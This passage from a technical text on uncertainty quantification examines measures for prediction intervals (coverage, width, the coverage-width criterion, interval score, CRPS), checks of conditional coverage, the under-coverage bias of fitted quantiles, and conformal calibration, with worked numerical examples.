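The usual measures on test data are the coverage (PICP), the mean width (MPIW), and the mean width divided by the range R of the outcomes (PINAW).

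PICP is only an estimate of the marginal coverage. If the true coverage is 90% and the n test cases are independent, its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), which is 0.95 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 3 points for 100. A network that covers 88.5% of 1,000 test outcomes may therefore have a true coverage of 90%. In a time series, neighbouring intervals often miss together, for example during the same storm, and the standard error is then larger than this formula gives.

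PINAW allows comparisons between data sets with different units, but the range R depends only on the largest and smallest outcomes. A single outlier that doubles R halves PINAW. R also tends to grow with the size of the test set. For Gaussian outcomes, it averages about 5.0 standard deviations with 100 cases and 7.7 with 10,000, so the same intervals would have a PINAW about a third lower on the larger set. *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark for networks pre-trained on tables, instead divides the mean width by the standard deviation of the outcomes, which does not keep growing with the size of the test set.

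Correct coverage is weak evidence of good intervals. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) demonstrate this in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* with 10,000 simulated cases. Each outcome came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that changed from case to case. The ideal forecaster knew this mean. The "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. Two others knew the mean but distorted their forecasts.

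| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |

All four forecasts have about the right coverage, but the climatological intervals are 41% wider than the ideal ones. Gneiting and colleagues recommend choosing the narrowest of the calibrated forecasts. Width alone is even less informative than coverage alone, since any network can produce narrow intervals.

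Kabir and colleagues also report the average failure distance (PINAFD), which measures how far missed outcomes fall outside the interval, but not how many there are. For the exponential delays with a mean of 10 minutes, outcomes above the upper bound exceed it by 10 minutes on average, wherever the bound lies. An interval from 0 to 6.9 minutes, which covers half the delays, therefore has the same average failure distance as one from 0 to 46.1 minutes, which covers 99%.

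### The coverage-width criterion as a score

The coverage width-based criterion combines the coverage and width of prediction intervals in one number. LUBE training minimises it, and researchers also use it to compare finished intervals. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) still uses it as the primary measure, and *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) also reports it.

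One weakness of the criterion is its sensitivity to chance. With a 90% target and 1,000 test cases, covering 899 outcomes instead of 900 roughly doubles the score, although one case is only about a tenth of the standard error. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) gives an example in which two sets of intervals have similar coverage, but the much narrower set scores 1.212 and the wider one scores 0.300.

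*Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"* (Pinson and Tastu, 2014) raises a more basic objection, arguing that a score should be proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a score as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by issuing the true distribution. A forecaster may be able to improve an improper score by issuing worse forecasts.

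Their counterexample uses outcomes between 0 and 1 with the density 12(x − ½)², which is high at both ends and zero in the middle. The probability of an outcome below x is 4(x − ½)³ + ½. Setting this to 0.05 and 0.95 gives the ideal equal-tailed interval, from 0.017 to 0.983. It covers exactly 90% of outcomes, so there is no penalty and the criterion equals its width, 0.966.

Now suppose a rival gives the full interval from 0 to 1 in a random 90% of cases, and the single point 0.5 in the rest. These intervals carry no information about the outcome. But they also cover 90% of outcomes, and their average width is 0.90, so they get the better score.

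The U-shaped density makes this possible. Extending the ideal interval to cover everything adds only 0.034 to its width, while collapsing every tenth full interval reduces the average width by 0.1. With Gaussian outcomes, the extra coverage would add more width than the collapsed intervals remove.

Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied in *Closure to the Discussion*, where they analysed how the criterion had affected their published results and discussed other ways to construct and evaluate intervals. According to Kabir and colleagues, Khosravi's group resolved most of the controversy by adding the penalty to the width instead of multiplying the two.

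Pinson and Tastu's counterexample also applies to the additive version. Neither version applies a penalty once coverage reaches the target, so the ideal intervals still score 0.966 and the rival 0.90. On a finite test set, the rival's coverage would fall below 90% about half the time and incur the penalty, but so would the coverage of the ideal intervals. If the rival issued the full interval in 93% of cases, its coverage over 1,000 cases would almost never fall below 90%, and its score of about 0.93 would still be better than 0.966.

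Kabir and colleagues' cost function handles this example correctly because it includes the failure distance. Outcomes that miss the point 0.5 are 0.375 away from it on average, compared with 0.009 for outcomes that miss the ideal interval. Adding width and failure distance gives 1.275 for the rival intervals and 0.974 for the ideal ones.

### Shorter intervals through random omission

*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general technique of the same kind, the "Prejudicial Trick", which can be added to any method that produces intervals at a chosen coverage level. With probability 1 − p, it replaces the interval with a single point. Otherwise it gives an interval with the higher coverage (1 − α)/p, so overall coverage stays at 1 − α.

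In one example, two doctors estimate recovery times. Past records show that 60% of patients recover within 4 years and 80% within 5. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells a random three-quarters of his patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 years". Both doctors' intervals cover 60% of patients, but Bob's average only 3.75 years, compared with 4 for Alice's.

The trick works when extra coverage adds less width per percentage point than the interval already has on average. Alice's interval has 0.067 years of width for each percentage point of coverage, and the next 20 points add only 0.05 years each. For a Gaussian outcome, each additional point adds more width than the last. Moving from 90% to 95% coverage widens the interval from 3.29 to 3.92 standard deviations. Bob's method would issue the wider interval 94.7% of the time, for an average width of 3.71, which is more than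 the original 3.29. Min and colleagues also include a Gaussian case in which the trick always makes the intervals longer.

When applied to a band of constant width around a point forecast, the trick shortened the average interval on nine of ten data sets, with almost no change in coverage. The largest reductions were about 5% on the star data and 4% on concrete strength and bicycle rentals. On one set of Facebook data, the width fell only from 20.81 to 20.80.

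These experiments show that the problem can occur with real data, but not how common it is. To imitate a badly specified model, Min and colleagues added a constant of 5 to 20 to the outcomes. A band around a forecast that is off by 10 must extend about 10 units before it covers many outcomes. Coverage then rises quickly as the band widens, and the trick works best in this situation.

A proposed safeguard is to measure interval stability, which is the variance of an interval's width when the same method runs repeatedly on the same input with the same calibration data, averaged over inputs. The constant band scored zero on every data set, and the trick scored between 0.58 and 1.26. A legitimate method that retrained its estimate of the local spread on each run scored between 0.01 and 1.41 and was less stable than the trick on two data sets.

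A high instability value therefore does not prove that a method uses a trick, and a value of zero does not rule one out, because the omissions need not be random. For example, a method could collapse the interval whenever the last digit of some irrelevant input is 7. It would give the same interval on every run, so its instability would be zero, but its coverage and width would be much the same as those of the random version.

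### The interval score

Robert Winkler proposed a better way to combine width and coverage in 1972. For a single interval and outcome, the interval score is

(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which Y falls outside the interval)

and lower is better. At the 90% level, each unit of distance outside the interval costs as much as 20 units of width. The courier who lost 2 cents for each minute of window width and 40 cents for each minute outside it had costs of exactly this form. As in that example, the expected score is lowest for the equal-tailed interval.

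The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of two pinball losses, one for L at the level α/2 and one for U at the level 1 − α/2. When the outcome is inside the interval, the two losses add up to α/2 times the width, and multiplying by 2/α gives the width. Training a network on these two pinball losses therefore also minimises its interval score. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the interval score is essentially the only choice for equal-tailed intervals if the score must treat both sides alike and stay the same when the interval and outcome shift together.

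In Pinson and Tastu's example, the interval score is 0.983 for the ideal intervals and 1.65 for the random ones. The random intervals score worse because outcomes that miss the point 0.5 usually fall far from it. The interval score also corrects the ranking in the earlier example with a quiet group and a noisy group, where all three methods below have 90% marginal coverage.

| Intervals | Average width | Mean interval score |
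|---|---|---|
| Constant band | 10.25 | 14.0 |
| Narrowest average | 7.66 | 10.9 |
| 90% coverage in each group | 8.22 | 10.3 |

Average width favours the second method, which covers only 83% of the noisy outcomes. The interval score favours equal coverage.

The mean interval score equals the mean width plus 2/α times the share of misses times the average failure distance. Applying this formula to Kabir and colleagues' published averages for wind power gives approximate scores, as percentages of the outcomes' range.

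| Loss | 80% intervals | 90% intervals | 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUBE | 8.7 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Wan | 5.5 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| Marín | 10.1 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Zhang | 7.2 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Kabir and colleagues | 5.6 | 7.1 | 8.4 |

Kabir and colleagues' method scores better than LUBE at 80% and 90% but not at 95%. Zhang's loss has the best score at 90% and 95%, although its coverage varied the most between networks. LUBE's 80% intervals are especially poor. They score 8.7, whereas LUBE's 95% intervals would score 6.0 if relabelled as 80% intervals, because the 80% intervals miss by much larger distances.

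### Why the shortest interval loses

The next table gives expected scores at the 90% level for the earlier log-normal outcome. Rounding makes some of the sums differ by 0.01.

| Interval | Width | Expected charge for misses | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | 4.99 | 3.44 | 8.42 |
| Gaussian, cut off at zero | 5.20 | 3.35 | 8.56 |
| Shortest | 3.58 | 5.61 | 9.18 |
| Gaussian | 7.11 | 3.35 | 10.46 |

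The shortest interval has the same coverage as the equal-tailed one and is 28% narrower, but its score is 9% worse. Nearly all its misses are in the long upper tail, where they exceed the bound by 2.8 on average. Even the Gaussian interval, cut off at zero, has a better score than the shortest interval, because its upper bound happens to be close to the 95% quantile.

Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) give a more extreme case in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*. For a skewed outcome between 0 and 1, the shortest 75% interval is 0.13 wide. A rival interval is wider, at 0.19, and covers only 70%, but its interval score is lower, and therefore better, at 0.26 against 0.29. This is because the score favors bounds near the equal-tailed quantiles, and the rival's bounds are closer to them.

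Changing the size of the penalty does not solve the problem in general. A quantity is elicitable if some loss is lowest, on average, only when the forecaster reports its true value. Means, quantiles and equal-tailed intervals are elicitable, but Brehmer and Gneiting show that the shortest interval is not elicitable for broad classes of distributions.

One of their examples, taken from earlier work, shows why. In distribution A, 90% of outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% lie between 2 and 5. In distribution B, 90% are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the other 10% again lie between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 for A and 0 to 2 for B. For any mixture of the two, it is 0 to 2, because even a small share of B reduces the coverage of the interval from 0 to 1 to below 90%.

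Suppose some loss had its lowest expected value only at the shortest interval. The interval from 0 to 1 would then have a lower expected loss than the interval from 0 to 2 under A, and a higher one under B. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under A and B, so the difference between the two intervals' expected losses changes smoothly from one sign to the other as the share of B rises from 0 to 1. At some share in between, the two intervals tie. But the interval from 0 to 2 should alone have the lowest expected loss under every mixture, so no such loss can exist.

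Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to classes that contain a distribution with a gap on each side of its shortest interval, along with shifted, rescaled and mixed versions of that distribution. They also prove it for count distributions with a single peak. They leave open whether it holds for distributions with a positive density everywhere, including the Gaussian mixtures that Bishop's networks output.

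Counts cause difficulties for equal-tailed intervals too. Suppose the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Four equal-tailed 80% intervals are valid, from "1 to 2" up to "0 to 3", with coverage between 80% and 100%. All four have an expected interval score of 3, so coverage above the nominal level is not necessarily a fault when outcomes are counts.

A loss that adds a penalty for low coverage to the interval's width can still produce the shortest interval, but the right penalty depends on the distribution. Lowering coverage from 90% to 89% narrows the shortest interval by 2.8% for a Gaussian outcome and by 5.4% for the log-normal one. If the penalty for each missing percentage point equals 4% of the width, this reduction lowers the loss for the log-normal outcome but not for the Gaussian one.

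The interval score therefore favours quantile regression over methods that aim for the shortest interval, while mean width at equal coverage favours the shortest-interval methods. Askanazi and colleagues write that shortest intervals are usually evaluated by comparing the average lengths of those with correct coverage. This doesn't give a useful ranking when every method's coverage is slightly below the target.

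### Scoring all levels at once

A network that outputs a whole distribution provides intervals at every level, and one score can assess them together. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels between 0 and 1. An equivalent definition is

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ Y)]² dx

where F(x) is the predicted probability of an outcome at or below x, and 1(x ≥ Y) is 0 below the actual outcome and 1 from there upwards. The CRPS is proper, and it has the same units as the outcome.

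The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, so all three kinds of forecast can be compared directly. For the log-normal outcome, the best point forecast is the median, which has an expected CRPS of 1.13. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance scores about 0.98, and the true distribution scores 0.86. Learning the spread and learning the shape therefore improve the score by similar amounts here. In Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, the CRPS was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.78 for the climatological one, even though their coverage was nearly the same.

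Forecasters often report only some quantiles. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of cases and deaths in the United States, asked each team for a median and 11 central intervals, from 10% to 98%. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues explain how to combine the interval scores and the absolute error of the median into a weighted interval score. They weight each interval score by α/2 and the median's error by ½. With many evenly spaced levels, the result approximates the CRPS.

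A score averaged over all levels can look good even when the intervals are poor at the one level that matters. A power company that needs reliable 98% intervals should look at the interval score for that level. The interval score also suits a network that outputs only two quantiles, because the score needs no others.

Askanazi and colleagues would go further and replace interval forecasts with full distributions, partly because distributions are easier to compare with proper scores. The evaluation would then no longer depend on whether intervals should have equal tails, although a user who wants an interval would still have to choose which one to take from the distribution.

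### Checking conditional coverage

A proper score favours correct quantiles at every input, but a good average score does not show where a network fails. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) addresses this by splitting the interval score into parts. Most other checks test whether the misses follow a pattern.

One common check groups the test cases by interval width and measures coverage in each group. In the two-group example, it would reveal the uneven coverage of the intervals with the smallest average width, since the narrow ones cover 97% of outcomes and the wide ones 83%. It would also detect the Prejudicial Trick, whose zero-width intervals cover almost no outcomes. But it cannot detect uneven coverage when all the intervals have the same width, because width then can't separate the cases into groups.

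Grouping by the inputs avoids that limitation but requires well-chosen groups and plenty of data. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) recommends hundreds of cases per group to measure coverage to within about a percentage point. With 20 groups of 100 cases, the lowest measured group coverage would average about 84% even if every interval had exactly 90% coverage. Grouping by input also does not detect the Prejudicial Trick, which omits intervals regardless of the input.

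The forecaster can instead search for the region with the lowest coverage. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage in any large enough slice of the input space between two parallel planes. The search tends to pick slices where coverage is low only by chance, so *TabReliBench* searches one half of the test data and measures coverage in the selected slice on the other half.

The two training penalties of Feldman and colleagues can also check conditional coverage without dividing the data into groups. One is the correlation between interval width and coverage, and the other is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a broader measure of their dependence. Both should be zero if conditional coverage is correct, but *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) points out that constant-width intervals can also have zero correlation.

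Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) compared these checks in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*. They simulated outcomes whose spread depended on only one of eight inputs, and tested a constant band and the true quantiles on 1,500 cases. Both had about 90% marginal coverage. A useful check should give clearly different results in the two columns.

| Check | Constant band | True quantiles |
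|---|---|---|
| Average coverage gap, grouped by input | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74% | 79% |
| Correlation of width and coverage | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| HSIC | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Braun and colleagues' measure | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| True average gap | 9.8 points | 0 points |

The groups came from an automatic clustering of all eight inputs, so they did not correspond to the one input that mattered. The worst-slab check indicated a serious failure even when the intervals were perfect.

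Braun and colleagues' own measure uses a classifier trained to predict from the inputs whether an interval will contain its outcome. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can do better than always predicting a 90% chance. Otherwise, the classifier can learn which inputs have too much coverage and which have too little. The measure then takes cases the classifier did not train on and averages the excess coverage where the classifier predicted more than 90% and the shortfall where it predicted less. If each group contains half the cases, and coverage is 100% in the first and 80% in the second, the result is 10 percentage points.

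The true gap is at least as large as this measure on average, because a weak classifier misses some of the failures. On eight real data sets, the simple clustering method recovered about 34% of the largest gap that any method found, compared with 73% for the best classifier. A result near zero may therefore mean that coverage is even or that the classifier missed the uneven coverage.

In simulations, researchers can measure conditional coverage directly. *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (2024) draws 1,000 new outcomes at each test input and counts how many fall inside the interval. Because of sampling error, the measured coverage of even perfect 90% intervals would differ from 90% by about 0.8 percentage points on average.

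### What a sound comparison reports

A comparison should first state the nominal level and whether the intervals are meant to be equal-tailed or as short as possible. It should then give PICP with its standard error, the number of test cases, and separate counts of the outcomes above and below the interval. For the log-normal outcome, these counts would show that all the Gaussian interval's misses are above its upper bound. Mean width is easiest to interpret in the outcome's own units, so it should be given in those units alongside any normalised value.

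Comparisons of equal-tailed intervals should mainly report the mean interval score, with the standard error of the difference between methods. Large misses are rare but add large penalties, so this score is noisy. With 1,000 log-normal outcomes, the standard error of the equal-tailed interval's mean score is about 0.80, slightly more than its expected advantage of 0.76 over the shortest interval. Averaging the case-by-case differences between the two scores reduces the standard error to 0.24. Comparisons of shortest intervals should mainly report mean width at matched coverage, measured on data not used for the matching. If the methods output whole distributions, the comparison should also include the CRPS.

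The comparison should also include coverage within groups that the researchers chose before seeing the results, and a classifier-based estimate of the remaining coverage gaps. It should report how much each figure varies between training runs and how many runs failed, because averaging only the successful runs can make an unreliable method look good.

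## Errors in the learned bounds and what calibration repairs

A flexible network trained on the pinball loss would output the right quantile at every input if it had unlimited data, but with limited data its intervals tend to be too narrow on new examples. Its bounds can also be badly wrong for inputs unlike any in the training data. Forecasters often adjust the bounds with held-out data, which can restore the right coverage on average but not at each input.

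### Why fitted quantiles cover too little

Fitted quantiles cover too little even when the model has exactly the right form, as Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*. In their setting, each outcome is a weighted sum of d Gaussian inputs plus noise, and the forecaster fits a weighted sum plus a constant to n examples. The model could therefore represent the true quantile perfectly. For a quantile level τ above ½, when d and n are both large and d/n is small, the share of new outcomes below the fitted quantile is about

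τ − (τ − ½) × d/n

With ten examples for every input variable, d/n is 0.1, and the fitted 90% quantile covers only 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 86% of new outcomes. The same shortfall applies to lower quantiles, so each end of an equal-tailed 90% interval misses 9.5% of outcomes instead of 5%, and the interval covers about 81%. The formula is the same for any smooth noise distribution, so choosing quantiles over a Gaussian doesn't avoid the problem.

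Errors in the fitted weights reduce coverage by making the bound too high for some inputs and too low for others. Outcomes become rarer further out in the tail, so raising the bound adds less coverage than lowering it by the same amount removes. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, so the 90% quantile lies 1.28 above the mean. If the fitted bound is 0.5 too high for half the inputs and 0.5 too low for the other half, it covers 96% of outcomes in the first half and 78% in the second. The bound is then right on average but covers 87% of outcomes instead of 90%.

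The fitted constant also has an error, which can raise or lower coverage depending on the noise. Bai and colleagues show that, in the linear setting, the errors in the weights always affect coverage more than this error does.

The shortfall is much worse when a linear model has many more weights than examples, because the model can then fit every training outcome exactly. If the noise is symmetric, an "upper quantile" fitted by gradient descent covers only about half of new outcomes, whatever its target level. A lower quantile trained the same way would converge to the same fit, so the interval would have zero width.

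The formula does not cover neural networks, but Bai and colleagues also tested them in experiments. The table shows the coverage of a 90% upper quantile on four of the six real data sets they used. The small network has 64 units in each hidden layer and the large one has 512.

| Data set | Linear model | Small network | Large network | Large network, only last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
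| Crime rates | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 87.9% |
| Bicycle rentals | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Student achievement | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| Medical spending | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 89.2% |

Freezing all but the last layer of the large network removes most of the shortfall, so the cause is how much of the network is trained rather than its total size. Even the large network came close to 90% coverage on the bicycle data, which have 8,708 training examples and only 18 inputs. The crime data have 1,599 examples and 100 inputs. These coverage figures are for one bound only, and an interval also loses coverage at the other end.

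### Corrections without held-out data

One remedy is to train at a more extreme level. Solving the formula for τ gives a training level of 94.4% for a target coverage of 90% when d/n = 0.1. This calculation is valid only for the linear setting with a small d/n.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, choose the level from the data instead. For each training example, they check whether a model fitted to all the others would cover it, and they pick the level at which 90% of the examples are covered. This would normally take a separate fit for every example, but they show that one fit is enough. Solving the regression also gives each example a number, called a dual variable, whose sign indicates whether a model fitted without that example would cover it.

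In their simulations, adjusting the level works up to a d/n of about 0.1. Beyond that, even a level close to 100% gives too little coverage, so they also penalize large weights.

Their second correction fixes the constant term before refitting the weights, and chooses the constant by the same check. The third refits the model for every new case, with a trial value in place of the unknown outcome, so that the new case affects the fit just as the training examples do. This method now uses a fixed cutoff. An earlier version used a random one, and in one simulation its average bound changed by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on the draw.

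Gibbs and colleagues tested 90% intervals on crime rates, with 400 training examples, and on how often people shared news articles, with 200. As they added inputs, the coverage of ordinary quantile regression fell further below 90%, while all three corrections kept coverage close to that target. Adjusting the level or the constant gave the shortest intervals of the methods with accurate coverage. Refitting for each new case gave wider intervals, but its misses were less closely related to the inputs.

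These corrections are for linear models. The shortcut for leaving out one example depends on the fitting problem being convex, meaning it has no false minima, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. A forecaster would have to retrain a network many times to make the same check, so setting some data aside is usually more practical.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The bounds are inaccurate for inputs with too few training examples nearby. Where there are no examples, the training loss does not directly constrain the bounds, and the network's structure determines them, even when the network is very simple.

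Suppose the upper bound is U = wx, with a single weight w, and that all the training outcomes are at x = 1 and follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a 95% interval, training gives w = 1.96. At x = 2 the network outputs 3.92, whatever the true spread is there. The interval widens because x is larger, not because the input is unfamiliar. At x = 0.5, which is just as unfamiliar, the same network halves the interval.

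To account for model uncertainty, Pearce and colleagues train several networks from different random starting weights and widen the interval where they disagree. If Ū is the average of the networks' upper bounds at an input and s_U is their standard deviation, the upper bound of the ensemble is

Ū + 1.96 s_U

The ensemble's lower bound is the average of the networks' lower bounds minus 1.96 times their standard deviation. If five networks give upper bounds of 3.1, 3.6, 3.9, 4.4 and 5.0, the average is 4.0 and the standard deviation is 0.73, so the ensemble's upper bound is 4.0 + 1.96 × 0.73 = 5.43.

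The method is meant to avoid assuming a distribution for the noise, but using 1.96 as the multiplier for model uncertainty assumes that the networks' bounds follow a Gaussian distribution. With only five networks, the estimated standard deviation is also typically off by about a third.

A more serious assumption is that disagreement between the networks reflects their error. Five copies of the one-weight network, all trained on the same data, would learn the same w and so make the same prediction at x = 2. Larger networks can differ in more ways away from the training data, but they can still all make the same error.

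When the disagreement does reflect the error, the ensemble formula makes the interval too wide. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the interval's centre has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances add, so the correct 95% interval extends 1.96 × √1.25 = 2.19 either side of the centre. The ensemble formula instead adds the two margins, giving 1.96 × 1.5 = 2.94, which covers about 99%.

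### Split conformal prediction

Conformal calibration uses held-out data to correct a trained network's intervals, and it guarantees their marginal coverage even if the network is poor. In split conformal prediction, the simplest version, the forecaster trains a network on one part of the data and scores each case in the other part, the calibration set, usually by the absolute error of a point forecast.

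Suppose there are nine calibration cases and the target is 80% coverage. The forecaster sorts the nine errors by size, takes the eighth smallest, say 3 minutes, and gives every new forecast a margin of ±3 minutes. If the new case comes from the same population as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten errors, so it has an 8/10 probability of being no larger than the eighth smallest calibration error.

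With m calibration cases, the forecaster uses the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up. If there are no ties, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(m + 1). A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration cases, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. With fewer cases, k is larger than m, and only an infinite interval would satisfy the guarantee.

The guarantee requires the calibration and test cases to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one population meet this requirement, but successive days in a time series usually do not.

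The stated probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. The true coverage of 90% intervals varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for sets of 100 cases and about 0.9 points for sets of 1,000.

When conformal calibration uses the absolute error as its score, every interval has the same width. The intervals then cover too many outcomes in the quiet group and too few in the noisy one, even though their average coverage is formally guaranteed.

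### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano and colleagues apply the same idea to learned quantiles. The network first learns a lower bound L and an upper bound U from the training data. For each calibration case, the forecaster then calculates

E = max(L − Y, Y − U)

The score E is the distance from the outcome to the nearer bound, positive if the outcome lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. The forecaster takes the k-th smallest score, Q, and uses [L − Q, U + Q] as the interval for new cases.

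The next table shows nine calibration trips, with times in minutes. The network's intervals were meant to cover 80% of trips but covered only five of these nine.

| Network's interval | Actual time | Score E |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 7 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 to 9 | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| 5 to 12 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 to 15 | 10.0 | −4.0 |
| 6 to 15 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 to 20 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
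| 8 to 20 | 18.0 | −2.0 |

The eighth smallest score is 1.0, so the forecaster moves every bound outwards by one minute. For new trips, a network interval of 4 to 6 minutes becomes 3 to 7, and one of 8 to 20 becomes 7 to 21. The adjusted intervals cover at least 80% of new trips on average, by the same argument about ranks.

If the network's intervals are too wide, Q is negative and the adjustment narrows them. A large negative Q can leave the narrowest intervals empty. With Q = −1.5, the interval from 4 to 6 would have a lower bound of 5.5 and an upper bound of 4.5.

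The calibrated intervals keep the network's differences in width and its skew, which are their main advantage over a constant band. But calibration widens every interval by the same number of minutes, which in the example doubles the width of the shortest interval and adds only a sixth to the longest. It also moves both bounds outward by the same amount, although three of the four misses were above the upper bound.

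### What one correction cannot repair

A shared correction can give the right average coverage but leave the pattern of widths wrong. Suppose a network has learned correct 90% intervals for the quiet group, whose standard deviation is 1, but intervals half as wide as they should be for the noisy group, whose standard deviation is 4.

| Intervals | Width, quiet | Width, noisy | Coverage, quiet | Coverage, noisy | Overall coverage |
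|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own | 3.29 | 6.58 | 90% | 59% | 74% |
| After one shared correction | 6.97 | 10.26 | almost 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Correct | 3.29 | 13.16 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Calibration more than doubles the width of the quiet group's intervals, which were already right, and still leaves the noisy group's too narrow. Multiplying every width by one factor, instead of adding a constant, would give 99% coverage for the quiet group and 81% for the noisy group, which is hardly better.

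If the forecaster knows the two groups, calibrating each one separately solves the problem. The quiet group then needs no correction, and the noisy group's bounds each move outwards by 3.29. This requires enough calibration cases in each group, and coverage can still vary within a group.

No method can extend the guarantee to every individual input without assumptions about the data. If an input such as temperature is continuous, the calibration data almost certainly contain no case with exactly the same value as a new one, so they cannot be used to rule out that outcomes there behave quite differently from those at neighbouring values. An interval that must be valid for every possible distribution would have to be infinitely long.

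Barber and colleagues examined a weaker requirement, that intervals have the right coverage only within every group that makes up at least a certain share of the population. A crude way to meet it is to raise overall coverage until no such group can contain too many misses. For 90% coverage in every group of at least 5%, the overall miss rate must be no more than 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. For a Gaussian outcome, a 99.5% interval is 71% wider than a 90% interval. Barber and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method can do substantially better than the crude one.

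The impossibility result is only about guarantees. A network can still learn intervals with nearly even coverage if outcomes at similar inputs have similar distributions, but the forecaster has to check the coverage on data.

### Training for even coverage

Minimizing the pinball loss gives the right quantile at every input only if the network can represent all of those quantiles. Otherwise, training tends to leave errors where they add least to the average loss, which can make coverage uneven across inputs.

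Suppose both bounds of a correct 90% interval move inwards by 0.5. Coverage falls to 75% in the quiet group but only to 87% in the noisy group, where outcomes are more spread out. In general, if f is the density at a quantile and the network misestimates that quantile by a small amount e, coverage changes by about f × e. The squared coverage error is therefore about f²e², while expected pinball loss increases by about ½fe². The density at the bounds is four times as high in the quiet group, so the same error in a bound increases the squared coverage error 16 times as much as in the noisy group, but the pinball loss only four times as much.

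*Colorful Pinball* aligns the two measures by multiplying each example's pinball loss by an estimate of the density f. Its method starts from a point forecast and trains a network to predict the 88%, 90% and 92% quantiles of the absolute error at each input. The estimate of f is 0.04, the probability between the outer two quantiles, divided by the distance between them. The network then adjusts its 90% quantile using the weighted loss, and a final conformal step corrects the marginal coverage.

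When the two outer quantiles are very close, the weight can become extremely large. The stabilised version limits the largest weights and mixes the weighted loss with the ordinary one.

The next table shows Braun and colleagues' classifier-based estimate of the average coverage gap, in percentage points, for the three data sets with a single outcome. The values are averages over 20 runs, and lower is better.

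| Method | Bicycle rentals | Diamond prices | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant band | 6.0 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Error quantiles, ordinary loss | 2.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Error quantiles, weighted loss | 2.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Error quantiles, weighted and stabilised | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The stabilised version had the smallest estimated gap on all eight data sets in the study, although its lead over conformalized quantile regression on the superconductor data set was negligible. Without stabilisation, weighting made the result on that data set worse.

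Most of the improvement over a constant band comes from letting the width vary at all. The intervals in the last three rows are symmetric around the point forecast because they use quantiles of the absolute error. When outcomes are skewed, nearly all the misses can fall on one side despite even total coverage. The same weighting could apply to separate lower and upper quantiles, but these experiments do not test that.

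### Calibration with skewed noise

A forecaster can keep the lopsided shape by calibrating the two ends separately, using misses below the interval to correct the lower bound and misses above it to correct the upper bound. For a 90% interval, this guarantees at most a 5% chance of a miss on each side, but it can make the interval wider than one shared correction would.

Learning separate distances above and below a point forecast also uses the data less efficiently when the noise is symmetric, because neither distance is estimated using information from the other side. Allain, Da Veiga and Staber (2026), in *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares*, propose learning both distances with a penalty on the difference between them. A strong penalty makes the interval symmetric, and a weak one allows each distance to fit the errors on its own side. The data determine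 the strength of the penalty, and a conformal step then corrects the coverage.

Allain and colleagues compared the new method with conformalized quantile regression on simulated data with log-normal noise whose spread changed with the input. With 2,000 training examples, the new method's 90% intervals had an average width of 2.00, against 2.44 for conformalized quantile regression. They also measured coverage on each side of the interval in the worst region of inputs, where the target was 95%. The new method reached 87% and conformalized quantile regression 84%, so neither fully adapted to the noise.

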